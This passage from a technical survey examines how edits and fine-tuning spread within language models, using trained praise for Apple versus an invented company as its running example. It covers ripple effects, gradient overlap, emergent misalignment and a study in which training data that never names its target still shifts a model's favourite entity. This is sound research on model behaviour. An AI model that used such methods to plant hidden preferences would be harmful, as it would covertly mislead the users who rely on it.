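Edits still often fail to carry over to their consequences. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) reported success rates above 90% for direct edits but hardly more than 50% for their consequences, and linked the latter to GradSim, which measures how similar the gradients of two facts are. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) still calls performance on such tasks unsatisfactory. It adds that methods like ROME are especially prone to overfitting to the edited subject, as one would expect if all questions about a subject use similar keys.

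### Repeating an answer and working one out

Some apparent propagation is just the model repeating words from the edit. *PropMEND* (Liu, Durrett and Choi, 2025) reports that, in 1,373 of 2,959 RippleEdits questions whose answers should reflect the edit, the right answer appears word for word in the edited sentence. Questions on subject aliasing and Compositionality II are designed this way, since their answer is always the new object.

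The team continued training a one-billion-parameter Llama model on the edited sentence. Unlike Cohen and colleagues, they kept the questions that the model could not have answered before, so the scores are lower. Training raised accuracy on the word-for-word questions from 11.6% to 76.0%, but accuracy on the others fell from 9.2% to 7.8%. Putting the sentence in the prompt instead raised accuracy on the others to 22.4%.

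The word-for-word questions are the better guide to dispositions, because a model trained to praise Apple can also praise a related name, such as Steve Jobs, by repeating the response it learned, without working out a new answer. The poor results on other questions are therefore weak evidence that praise would stay narrow. Ordinary training can evidently carry a response over to other descriptions of the same subject. Some of that gain may be indiscriminate, though. The same training lowered accuracy from 27.7% to 16.0% on facts that should have stayed the same, counting only questions whose answer was not in the edited sentence.

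### Teaching a model about something new

When an entity is new to a model, there is no old answer to overwrite. In *Can LMs Learn New Entities from Descriptions?*, Onoe, Zhang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned small models on a one-sentence definition of an entity and tested what the models could infer from it, which they call entity knowledge propagation. For example, a model that has learned that *Dracula* is a horror series should complete "*Dracula* makes me feel" with "scared" and not "athletic". The test entities included new television programmes, natural disasters and some fabricated people.

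On these simple multiple-choice questions, fine-tuning raised the accuracy of GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion weights, from 34% to 58%, almost as high as putting the definition in the prompt (60%). But fine-tuning on one unfamiliar name also lowered the model's accuracy on the same kind of question about other entities, from 34% to 18%.

The second test used real Wikipedia sentences about new entities, and the benefit of fine-tuning nearly disappeared. Onoe and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the correct words higher probability. Fine-tuning lowered it only from 38.8 to 36.8, while putting the definition in the prompt lowered it to 22.5. Fine-tuning helped much more when the missing words were already in the definition, lowering perplexity from 21.1 to 12.1. Answers about other entities hardly changed, but each training step was also more than a hundred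 times smaller than in the first test.

Better training methods can close part of the gap. In *Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation*, Padmanabhan, Onoe and colleagues (2023) had a model write several continuations of a definition, then trained it to make the same word predictions on those continuations without the definition as it would with it. For Llama 2 7B, this lowered perplexity on sentences about new entities from 8.6 to 7.8, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 9.0 and putting the definition in the prompt lowered it to 7.2. For well-known entities such as SpaceX and Eminem, the method also worked far better than fine-tuning, apparently by bringing back knowledge that the model already had.

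Padmanabhan and colleagues' method hardly changed GPT-2 XL's predictions about unrelated entities when they used it to teach true definitions of new entities. But when they used it to teach false facts, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, the model's score on neighbouring facts fell from 53.7 to 22.8. Fine-tuning and ROME lowered that score even further, to 10.5 and 13.8. The two tests use different measures, and the second covers closer neighbours, but the difference in results is another sign that contradiction may explain some of the apparent effect of fame in RippleEdits.

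When a new name does affect others, it seems to affect unfamiliar names most. For instance, when Nutter and colleagues trained a model on an invented company, other invented names also came to seem real to the model. Sutradhar and Roger found that famous fictional entities were largely unaffected by similar training. The gap between the probability of "real" for real entities and for invented names fell from 0.94 to 0.62, while the gap between real entities and famous fictional ones stayed close to its original 0.99. Familiarity apparently protected a name, whether or not the thing it named existed. This fits the rival view that an invented name affects other names of its own kind, though only for beliefs.

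Prior knowledge can also let fine-tuning improve a model's recall of facts that the training data left out. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) fine-tuned a model to match terms from the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of what genes do, with their code numbers. The model then gave the correct code for 5.8% of the terms missing from the training data, all of which it had got wrong before. It did better on codes that appear often in biomedical papers. It almost never succeeded on the 338 terms whose codes it could not produce before fine-tuning, even in repeated, highly random attempts. Training on some facts had evidently helped the model retrieve others that it half knew, which could not happen with an invented name because the model has no prior knowledge of it.

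### Joining a new fact to an old one

Brindlock's name is new, but its biography could connect it to people and places that the model knows well, a situation the experiments so far leave out. Liu and colleagues built a second dataset, Controlled RippleEdit, in which each invented person or company has links to three well-known entities. In one example, Adam Jacobson was born in the United States, spent most of his adult life in South Korea and retired to China. The model then has to name, for instance, the currency of the country where Jacobson was born. The team chose this design because so many RippleEdits questions involve obscure entities, and a model doesn't know enough about them to propagate an edit.

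The model knew the familiar part of the answer, scoring 91% when asked directly about the currency of the United States and similar facts. Yet it hardly used this knowledge for the invented names:

| Method | Correct on invented names, familiar kinds of question | Correct when both known entities and relations are unfamiliar to the method |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 8.0% | 9.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 12.0% | 11.2% |
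| MEMIT | 16.0% | 9.6% |
| PropMEND | 64.0% | 17.7% |
| New facts in the prompt | 63.1% | 51.9% |

PropMEND, the team's own method, uses a second network to adjust the gradient, as MEND does, but trains that network so that the edited model can answer questions about an edit's consequences. A version with a larger network and more training scored 98.5% on familiar kinds of question, but only 17.8% when neither the known entities nor the relations had appeared in its training. The model therefore already had the associations of known entities, and an update designed for the purpose could link an invented name to them, which ordinary fine-tuning mostly failed to do.

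Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, varied which of two facts was new. In their first experiment, both facts were new. They fine-tuned models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on statements such as "Russ is married to Hay" and, separately, "Hay was born in Showing". The training data also contained worked two-step questions about 450 other trios of this kind, to show the models how to combine such facts. The models learned the single facts almost perfectly. They could also say where Russ's spouse was born if they wrote out the steps, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

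Two attempts to help the models failed. One was to train the first fact of each pair into the lower layers and the second into the higher ones, so that the model could look them up in the right order. The other was to reward the model for representing the intermediate person, Hay, in its internal state. Putting both facts in the same training document did help, and the model then answered some of the questions without written steps.

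The result changed when one of the facts came from pretraining. The team taught Llama 3 8B facts linking invented people to real things, such as that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They then asked about the real thing without naming it, for example who created Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language. Across 17 sets of such facts, the model answered about 20% of these questions correctly without writing out intermediate steps. It knew the real-world fact only about 65% of the time, so 65% was close to the highest score it could have reached.

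The researchers do not know why one familiar fact makes such a difference. They suggest the failures happen because the model learns to produce "Hay" as an answer in one context and to start from it in another, and its two internal representations of Hay do not match. The model would have seen Scala often in both roles during pretraining, which may be why it can use Scala to connect two facts.

The results of Balesni and colleagues suggest that praise should spread more easily from a known entity than from a new one. Suppose a model learns to praise Brindlock, which is new to it, and separately learns that Owen Tarrant founded it. To favour Tarrant for that reason, without writing out its reasoning, the model would have to combine two things it learned only in fine-tuning. A model trained to praise Apple would have to combine its new praise with a link to Jobs that it has known since pretraining,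 so the praise should reach Jobs more easily than Tarrant.

The parallel isn't exact, because they tested a new link followed by an old one, while the path from Jobs to Apple to praise runs from old to new. RippleEdits tests that order under Compositionality II, where the model must follow a link it already knew, from Paisley Park Records to Prince, and then the new link from Prince to his sibling. In GPT-2, ROME scored 37.7% on these questions, almost the same as the 37.9% for the opposite order. So the order may not matter much, though the questions had passed the filter described above, and their answer was always the trained word.

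The known entity's advantage would also depend on how the experimenter trains and tests the model. Brindlock would behave more like Apple if the documents that praise it also mentioned Tarrant, because praise could then reach the founder without the model combining separate facts. The same would happen if the model reasoned in writing before it answered, because it could recall that Tarrant founded Brindlock and then apply its attitude toward the company to Tarrant.

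How far this limit applies to the strongest current models is uncertain. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained 64 models of up to 8 billion weights from scratch on one to two trillion tokens and gave them an even simpler task. The prompt listed three people's birth years, then paired three other people with them, giving no year for the newcomers but only the name of the person whose birth year each one shared. When the models had to give the birth year of one of the other people without writing out steps, almost all scored within five percentage points of chance (33%). Only the 8-billion-weight models with the standard attention-based design reached about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements.

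The facts were in the prompt here, so the experiment tests the skill of combining facts, not how fine-tuning stores them. The skill was only beginning to emerge at that size, and Allen-Zhu expects that larger models may well learn it. Balesni and colleagues also saw signs that the gap between answers with and without written steps was narrowing as models grew. If larger models also learn to combine two facts from fine-tuning, an invented company's founder would be less isolated than these experiments suggest.

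## Why does training on one statement change others?

Balesni and colleagues tested whether a model can combine separate facts. Training a model on praise for Apple might also make it more positive about Steve Jobs without combining facts, because the model uses many of the same weights to process sentences about both. A short calculation gives the size of this effect for a single training step. Researchers have tested whether this calculation, or a substitute that requires less computation, predicts the side effects of real training.

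### The effect of one step

Suppose a model takes one step of gradient descent on a statement $x$, such as "Apple makes excellent phones". The loss is minus the log-probability of the statement, so a step that lowers the loss raises $\log p(x)$. If $g_x$ is the gradient of $\log p(x)$ and $\eta$ the learning rate, the step changes the weights by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, g_x$$

Now take another statement $y$, such as "Steve Jobs was a brilliant manager". When the weights change only slightly, $\log p(y)$ changes by about its own gradient times the change in the weights:

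$$\Delta \log p(y) \approx g_y \cdot \Delta\theta = \eta \; g_x \cdot g_y$$

The dot product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds the results. If the same changes in the weights make both statements more likely, the sum is positive, and training on $x$ also raises the probability of $y$. If the statements depend on different weights, the sum is close to zero. The error in this approximation shrinks with the square of the learning rate. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) uses the same expansion for models that process images and text, and treats the error as negligible when the steps are small. Influence functions, an older tool from statistics, use a similar approximation. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses them to estimate how a trained model would change if its training data contained one more example.

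Setting $y = x$ gives the direct effect, $\eta \, g_x \cdot g_x$. Dividing by it removes the learning rate:

$$\frac{\Delta \log p(y)}{\Delta \log p(x)} \approx \frac{g_x \cdot g_y}{g_x \cdot g_x} = \cos(g_x, g_y)\,\frac{|g_y|}{|g_x|}$$

This is the counterpart of normalised spread, before any correction for background. The cosine runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the directions of the two gradients match. The fraction after it compares their lengths.

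The formula has no term for meaning or logic. Training on $x$ makes a logical consequence of $x$ more likely only if their gradients overlap, and an irrelevant statement with the same overlap changes just as much. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) proves that the effect is also symmetric, so one step on praise for Apple changes praise for Jobs by as much as one step on praise for Jobs changes praise for Apple. However, if the two gradients differ in length, these changes differ as a share of each step's effect on the statement it trains on.

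Gradients change over the many steps of fine-tuning. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2025) tracked how the influence of training examples on other responses accumulates. As the model learned the answers to its training questions, it also became more likely to answer one question with the answer to another. The relative influence of examples on each other seems to stay roughly stable during fine-tuning. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) likewise found that the overlaps between gradients change in size but hardly in direction, so it uses overlaps from before training to predict effects throughout.

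This stability may not hold while a network is still learning how things are related. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) shows that, in a simplified, exactly solvable network, the influence between examples changes as the network learns a hierarchy of categories. The one-step formula is therefore probably more reliable for Apple, whose associations the model has already learned, than for Brindlock, which it has yet to learn to represent.

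### GradSim

In *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues tested whether overlapping gradients explain which consequences of an edit follow. Their measure, GradSim, is the cosine between the gradients of two facts, each consisting of a question $q$ and an answer $a$:

$$\text{GradSim}(x,y) = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta P(a_x|q_x),\ \nabla_\theta P(a_y|q_y)\big)$$

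Using probabilities instead of log-probabilities makes no difference here, because it changes only the length of each gradient.

The team edited facts in GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B with ROME and MEMIT, mainly using the popular subset of RippleEdits. For each consequence of an edit, they counted how many of 50 sampled responses contained the right answer. They also measured the gain in the right answer's log-probability, both on its own and divided by the gain for the edited fact. GradSim correlated with all these measures, at up to 0.85. The data points fell into two clusters, which the team attributes to successful and failed edits, so the gap between the clusters may account for part of the correlation.

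Three kinds of failure show what overlapping gradients do when logic demands something else. In the running example, an edit changes Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship from the United States to Syria:

- *Negation.* The edited models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". GradSim between the original and negated statements was very high, and their probabilities rose almost in step.
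- *Over-ripple.* When asked which language DiCaprio speaks, the models tended to answer "Syria" instead of "Arabic". The wrong answer had a much higher GradSim with the edited fact than the right one did.
- *Other languages.* Edits to Baichuan, a Chinese and English model, mostly failed to carry over from one language to the other. GradSim between the two versions of a fact was close to zero.

Qin and colleagues summarise all three as cases of low GradSim, but negation failed because GradSim was high. In all three cases, the trained answer spread wherever the gradients overlapped. Similarly, a developer who trained a model on "Apple is not trustworthy" might also make "Apple is trustworthy" more likely. A disposition trained in English could be much weaker in Chinese, at least in a model that stores the two languages as separately as Baichuan seems to.

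GradSim is an imperfect test of the one-step formula. It leaves out the gradients' lengths, and it uses the gradient of the *original* answer, whereas the edit trains a new one. ROME and MEMIT also don't take an ordinary gradient step on all the weights. The team acknowledges that the result is a correlation, so something else could cause both the overlap and the successful propagation.

Qin and colleagues also found no significant correlation between GradSim and the change in log-probability for facts that an edit should have left alone. They take this as a sign that GradSim is specific to real consequences. But according to the formula, overlap should change a fact whether or not that fact ought to change. So either GradSim is a poor stand-in for the true overlap, or something in these tests hid the effect. Either way, a high GradSim between praise for Apple and praise for Jobs would be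 weak evidence that the praise will spill over.

### Similar names, similar damage

*CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (Baser, Yildiz and colleagues, 2026) tested GradSim on unedited facts again, with a more favourable result. It used 1,000 pairs of an edited fact and a control fact, and applied five editing methods to GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 3 8B. The correlation between GradSim and the disturbance of the control facts ranged from 0.31 to 0.69. The paper may have found a relationship because it measured only the size of each change, while Qin and colleagues also took its direction into account.

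CLaRE, the researchers' own method, is simpler and did better. It takes the model's internal vector at the last token of each subject's name, about a third of the way up the network, and measures the cosine similarity between the vectors of two facts. This similarity correlated with the disturbance at between 0.70 and 0.92. Facts with a similarity below about 0.7 hardly changed, and above that point the changes grew sharply.

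Geva and colleagues showed that the vector at the end of a name carries much of what the model associates with the entity. CLaRE therefore suggests that damage spreads between entities with similar associations, which supports the main hypothesis. But its correlations probably make this relationship look stronger than it is. The team chose pairs to cover a wide range of effect sizes, which tends to raise a correlation, and its layer-by-layer analysis of the same pairs found correlations of only 0.62 to 0.71 for Llama 3. The editing methods are also related to ROME, whose side effects depend on the overlap between keys, so some of the relationship comes from the methods themselves and it could be weaker in ordinary fine-tuning.

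In GPT-J, the facts with the most close neighbours were about film stars. Kate Winslet's citizenship had a similarity above 0.7 with 1,257 of the 11,427 facts in the collection, and facts about Audrey Hepburn and Mark Wahlberg had nearly as many close neighbours. This fits the idea that famous entities have many close neighbours, although the count depends on which facts are in the collection, and it included no invented names. High similarity also only raises the risk that editing one fact will change another. When the team changed Denmark's capital to London in GPT-2 XL, the model's fact about Sweden's capital hardly changed, despite a similarity of 0.88 between the two.

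Editing one fact in a model can change others that a person would not list as related. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, compared two maps of about 30,000 facts, one based on links in a knowledge graph and the other on the similarity of the facts' vectors. In GPT-2 XL, they found no consistent relationship between a fact's distance from the edit in the knowledge graph and the damage to it. As they made 100 edits with MEMIT, the network of the most affected entities grew more like the similarity map and less like the knowledge graph. An experimenter who picked Apple's associates from Wikidata alone could therefore miss much of the effect on other entities.

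Similarity of meaning is also an unreliable predictor of whether training on one statement will change another. *GradientSpace* (2025) compared 500 pairs of sentences in Llama 2 7B and found that the similarity of their embeddings, vectors that represent meaning, poorly predicted the similarity of their gradients. In *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning* (2024), Matelsky, Ungar and Kording fine-tuned models on single examples to measure each example's influence directly. In a language model, that influence did not reliably decrease with distance in meaning, and it was not logically consistent.

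Closeness to the edited fact can even hinder propagation. In their analysis of RippleEdits, Huang and colleagues found that moderately similar keys were associated with more propagation, but very similar keys could be associated with less when the related facts needed different new answers. Damage kept rising with similarity. Praise is less likely to have this problem, because the same warm response can suit Apple, Jobs and the iPhone.

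### Predicting the spread of dispositions

The studies described so far concern facts. The largest test on dispositions is by Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. They used two methods to train four open models separately on each of 49 values from Anthropic's document on how it wants its Claude models to behave. They then used dilemmas to measure how training on one value had changed the models' adherence to 66 values.

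The team tried to predict these changes by comparing the values before training. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted the actual spread (a rank correlation of 0.05). The best methods based on the model's internal activations, recorded while it processed responses for and against a value, reached 0.45. So dispositions spread along similarities inside the model that don't appear in their written descriptions, but most of the variation remains unexplained.

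Training on one value and testing another gives a similar result to doing the reverse, but far from an identical one. A predictor that treats both directions alike could reach a correlation of at most 0.89 with the results. This ceiling makes the results look more symmetric than they are, because the team calculated it by comparing the results with an average of the two directions, which contains the results themselves. Random numbers would score about 0.7 on the same test.

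In emergent misalignment, training a model on narrow harmful examples, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, makes it behave harmfully elsewhere. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured how far 822 test prompts lay from the average training prompt in the model's activations before fine-tuning. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This figure is for averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, at the best layer, and single prompts would be harder to predict.

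Li and colleagues also rewrote the training data in another format, such as by turning medical advice into code with the same content, which cut misalignment by about half on average. If dispositions toward entities behave similarly, praise for Apple in product reviews would spread mainly to other requests for recommendations. An experiment that tested only company names would then miss part of the pattern.

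Evidence from gradients is less consistent. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) compared the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code samples with those of harmful answers that misaligned models had given to non-programming questions. The gradients of insecure code were more similar to those of the harmful answers, with an AUROC of 0.865 for a Mistral model but only 0.604 for a Qwen model. The relationship was weaker in models that the insecure code had not yet changed. Some of the similarity apparently forms during training, which limits what one can predict from gradients beforehand.

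Only one of these studies predicts favour toward named things. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, used training data that never visibly mentioned its target but still changed how often a model named it as its favourite animal, place or leader. They averaged the model's internal vectors over the training data and added the result to the untrained model's activations while it answered. These are the results for Qwen3-14B:

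| Target | Before training | After training | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

The method predicted the right direction for three targets, greatly underestimated the change for Reagan and was completely wrong about New York. These results favor the method, because the team tried several strengths for the added vector and reported the best result. They tested only the intended target, so the study doesn't show whether a preference for Reagan spread to his associates.

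### A toy model of Apple and Brindlock

Nobody has measured gradient overlap for a known entity and an invented name under otherwise equal conditions. A toy model can still show what the one-step formula implies, though it does not come from any published study and its numbers are illustrative.

Each entity $e$ has a list of features $f_e$, and the model's favour toward it is a weighted sum of them, $w \cdot f_e$. The gradient of this score with respect to $w$ is $f_e$. With a learning rate of 1, one training step on an entity $t$ therefore adds $f_t$ to the weights and changes the score of any entity $e$ by $f_t \cdot f_e$.

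There are three kinds of feature. *Category* represents being a company, *shared association* represents what the model links to both Apple and its associates, and *own identity* represents what distinguishes a name from all others. Apple has a value of 1 for category, 2 for shared association and 1 for its own identity. Its subsidiary Beats has the same values, but its identity is a different feature from Apple's. An unrelated company, such as a chain of bakeries, has 1 for category, 0 for shared association and 1 for its own identity.

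Training on Apple raises Apple's own score by 1² + 2² + 1² = 6. Beats gains 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5, and the bakeries gain 1. The table gives these changes, along with those for two versions of Brindlock, neither of which has any shared association:

| Trained entity | Direct effect | Beats | Bakeries | Beats, relative to direct effect | Bakeries, relative to direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 6 | 5 | 1 | 5/6 | 1/6 |
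| Brindlock, own identity 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Brindlock, own identity 0.5 | 1.25 | 1 | 1 | 4/5 | 4/5 |

The model's familiarity with a company determines which other companies the disposition spreads to. Favour toward Apple spreads mainly to Beats, while favour toward Brindlock spreads equally to Beats and the bakeries. How far it spreads depends on how well the model can tell the company's name apart from others. A single training step changes favour toward the bakeries by the same amount in all three cases, but a Brindlock with a weak identity needs almost five times as many steps as Apple to reach the same direct effect, and each of those steps also changes favour toward every other company.

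The total can therefore be larger for the invented name. With 10 associates like Beats and 1,000 companies like the bakeries, the relative changes add up to 175 for Apple, 202 for the distinctive Brindlock and 808 for the indistinct one. Yet normalised spread, which subtracts the background, would be 2/3 for Apple and zero for both Brindlocks. These figures illustrate the rival hypothesis that familiarity changes the direction of spread more than its amount. The spillover that Nutter and colleagues found among invented names looks like the weak-identity case.

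Different training data could change this. Suppose the training also includes many unrelated companies and keeps the model's favour toward them unchanged. The category feature then gains almost no weight, so favour toward Brindlock no longer spreads to other companies. Favour toward Beats still rises 4/5 as much as favour toward Apple, because the examples about unrelated companies don't train the model to distinguish Beats from Apple. Only examples about Apple's associates would train it to make that distinction.

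Apple and Samsung are rivals, but they share many associations, such as phones and chips. The toy model therefore predicts that training on praise for Apple should also make the language model warmer toward Samsung. For it to become cooler, the language model would need a feature with opposite signs for the two companies, or it would have to reason about their rivalry. The negation failures suggest that the simpler spread through shared associations can prevail even when the result makes no sense.

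Real models differ from this one in several ways. Their features interact, so a model can favour Apple only in shopping advice. The spelling of names also creates overlaps, as Kaplan and colleagues found with invented cities. Training steps become smaller as the model learns the training text. Most importantly, features change during training. If the model learns to recognise Brindlock as a particular company, the feature for its identity grows stronger, and a disposition that at first applied to the whole category may become narrower.

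## When does an arbitrary label spread to similar entities?

In the toy model, favour toward Apple spreads to Beats because the two companies share features. The emblem experiment by Mehri and Schütze tests a similar idea on real language models. A model that has learned that Paris's emblem is a crab can reliably give Munich the same emblem only by using what it already knew about the two cities.

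### The relabelling experiment

Each run starts from a relation the model learned in pretraining, such as which continent a place is in. Here the places are the subjects and the continents are the answers. Mehri and Schütze assigned each answer a random animal, such as crab for Europe and zebra for Asia, excluding animals close in meaning to any subject or answer. They then fine-tuned the model to match some of the places with their continent's animal and kept the other places for testing. Every relation had at least five answers, each with at least four training subjects and one held-out subject.

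The emblems belong to a novel, so they don't contradict the model's prior knowledge about the real Paris. The model was trained on each emblem 80 times, in four wordings, and tested with a fifth.

Mehri and Schütze did this for 70 relations and 11 open models with 2 to 27 billion weights. Every model learned its training labels perfectly in every relation, so differences in spread can't come from differences in how well the labels were learned. They measured spread by how often the model picked the right label for a held-out subject from among that relation's labels, so a general rise in the probability of animal names could not improve the score.

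### Measuring linear readability

Some relations spread much better than others. To predict which, Mehri and Schütze measured *linear readability* before any fine-tuning, meaning how accurately a simple linear classifier can read the original answer from the model's internal state. They took the vector $h$ at the last token of the subject's name, such as "Paris" in "Paris is located in", and reduced it to 16 numbers:

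$$z_k = \frac{v_k^\top (h - \mu)}{\sigma_k}, \qquad k = 1, \dots, 16$$

Here $\mu$ is the average vector, $v_1$ to $v_{16}$ are the directions along which the subjects' vectors vary most, and $\sigma_k$ is the amount of variation along $v_k$. The classifier then scores each answer with a weighted sum of the 16 numbers plus a constant, and converts the scores into probabilities. The method works if European places lie in one region of the space and Asian places in another, but fails if the model needs many more layers to compute a place's continent.

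A classifier can also do well by memorising its examples, so Mehri and Schütze scored it only on subjects it had not seen. They divided the fine-tuning subjects into ten parts and tested the classifier on each part after fitting it on the other nine. They chose which layer of the model to read using a further five-way split within each set of nine parts. They did not use the subjects held out from fine-tuning in this procedure. Finally, they subtracted the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer from the classifier's accuracy.

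### Readability predicts spread better than recall

The table gives correlations across the 70 relations, calculated separately for each model. Recall is the untrained model's accuracy on the original facts, such as which continent Paris is in.

| Predictor of spread | Correlation (range over 11 models) |
|---|---|
| Linear readability | 0.87 to 0.92 |
| Linear readability, controlling for recall | 0.79 to 0.86 |
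| Linear readability, controlling for how often the subjects occur in pretraining text | 0.85 to 0.91 |
| Linear readability, controlling for recall, subject frequency and the numbers of answers and subjects | 0.70 to 0.82 |
| Recall | 0.63 to 0.74 |
| Recall, controlling for linear readability | 0.40 to 0.58 |

The choice of labels hardly affected the correlation. When Mehri and Schütze repeated the experiment on one 2-billion-parameter model with 13 other kinds of label, such as artifacts and locations, the correlation stayed between 0.91 and 0.93.

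The models' mistakes are also linked to the classifier's answers. Since each animal stands for a continent, a model that gives Munich the zebra is treating it as Asian. Mehri and Schütze collected 37,571 such errors and checked whether each matched one of the classifier's top three answers, one of the model's own top three before fine-tuning, or one of several other explanations. If more than one matched, they split the error among them. The classifier's answers accounted for 21.5% of the errors, compared with 8.8% when the errors were randomly shuffled among subjects. The model's own earlier answers accounted for 11.5%, compared with 7.3%. Together the two account for only a third of all errors, but the link with the classifier holds for individual subjects as well as for whole relations.

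These correlations are very high, partly because the classifier and the fine-tuned model have almost the same task. Both learn from the same subjects and must generalize to new ones. The result is still informative, because fine-tuning could have used knowledge that only the model's later layers compute. Instead, it seems to have relied mainly on what was already easy to read at the name.

The small effect of subject frequency is some evidence against a simple version of the main hypothesis, in which labels spread further from more famous entities. But the control used the average frequency of all the subjects in a relation. Mehri and Schütze did not test whether a label spreads further from Paris than from an obscure French village, which would be much closer to the comparison between Apple and Brindlock.

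### Active and inert facts

Mehri and Schütze call a fact *active* if it supports learning beyond recall of the fact itself, and *inert* if the model can recall it but can't build on it in a given task. The same fact could be inert in one task and active in another. A model that can name a company's founder may therefore still fail to extend its attitude toward the company to the founder.

A fact's readability seems to depend on how often its subject and answer appear together in the pretraining text. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) used a related measure. For each factual relation, the researchers fitted one linear map from the subject's vector to the model's answer, then tested whether changing the vector using the map changed the answer as intended. Success correlated at 0.82 with how often subjects and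 answers occurred together, but only at 0.66 with how often the subjects occurred at all. Even early in pretraining, the map worked almost perfectly once the average pair in a relation had occurred together about 1,000 times for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, or 4,000 times for the 1-billion-parameter one.

So for a particular path, how often a company's name appears near that of its founder or parent company may matter more than the company's total number of mentions. Links between companies and people may also be less readable than some others. Of five relations that Merullo and colleagues highlight, the one between companies and their chief executives ranked fourth, behind countries' largest cities, countries' currencies and companies' headquarters.

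Repeating a fact in the same words does not ensure that a model can answer questions about it. In a 2023 paper in the *Physics of Language Models* series, Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. They fine-tuned the models to answer questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. With one biography per person, the models could reproduce the biographies almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. With five biographies per person, which gave the same facts in different words and orders, accuracy rose to 96.6%.

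In the models trained on single biographies, nearly linear classifiers could identify the employer from the person's name with only 2% accuracy, about the same as guessing. The employer became readable only just before the biography stated it. The models had apparently learned something like "the person born on this date who studied at this university works at Meta", which doesn't help when a question gives only the name. With five varied biographies, nearly all the facts were readable directly after the name. When only some people, whom Allen-Zhu and Li call celebrities, had varied biographies, facts about the others also became easier to extract.

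An experimenter who teaches a model about Brindlock should therefore vary the wording and order of the training documents. Otherwise the model may be able to recite that Owen Tarrant founded the company without being able to use that fact in any other way. If the model then didn't extend its praise to Tarrant, the cause could be poor teaching rather than the invented name.

### When fine-tuning reaches facts it did not repeat

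In *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers*, Xu and Chen (2025) explain mathematically how fine-tuning on questions about some people can let a model recall facts about others. In their simplified model, pretraining stores each fact through the phrases that express it, such as "was born in" or "hails from". Fine-tuning connects the question format to these phrases. Once it has connected enough of them, the model can also answer questions about people who weren't in the fine-tuning data.

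Suppose there are $R$ such phrases in total, that pretraining used $K$ of them for each frequently stated fact, and that fine-tuning covers $n$ of these facts. If there are enough fine-tuning examples and several other conditions hold, the error rate on the remaining questions is at most

$$R \exp\left(-\frac{nK^2}{2R^2}\right)$$

With 20 phrases in total, five phrases per fact and 200 fine-tuning examples, this limit is about 4%. With two phrases per fact, it is above 100%, so it doesn't rule out any error rate. Xu and Chen also prove that when $nK$ is too small relative to $R$, the error can stay substantial, meaning the model may fail to recall facts in the new format even though it has stored them.

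The proofs assume that all token vectors are at right angles to each other, which rules out similarities between names. Some of their predictions still held in larger models. When Xu and Chen fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on questions about capitals, it answered 26.4% of questions correctly after training on places with many Wikipedia page views and 20.9% after training on less viewed places. This is a small sign that training on well-known entities carries over better, though here the model carried over the ability to answer a type of question.

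### From labels to praise

Mehri and Schütze's design required several subjects for each answer, which rules out relations such as company to founder, where most answers apply to a single company. Their results cover labels that spread between entities with something in common, such as two companies based in the same city. They don't show whether a label would spread from Apple to Steve Jobs. If anything, they are a better guide to whether it would spread to Samsung, which shares many readable properties with Apple. They also fit the toy model's prediction that praise for Apple could make a model warmer toward its rival.

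Emblems also differ from attitudes because each subject has only one emblem. A model that assigns the crab to Munich has to reject the zebra for that city, but it can praise any number of companies.

Mehri and Schütze also trained on many subjects at once, with different labels for different groups, which affects where a label spreads. Suppose the model represents Paris by two features, "in Europe" and "capital city". One training step on "Paris goes with crab" strengthens the link from both features to the crab. Munich and Tokyo each share one of these features, so they become equally likely to get the crab. A step on "Tokyo goes with zebra" then weakens the links from "in Asia" and "capital city" to the crab by the same amount. Only "in Europe" still makes the crab more likely, so the label spreads to Munich and not to other capitals. Training a model on praise for Apple alone provides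 no such contrast, so the praise could spread to entities that share any of Apple's readable properties.

### Labels on invented names

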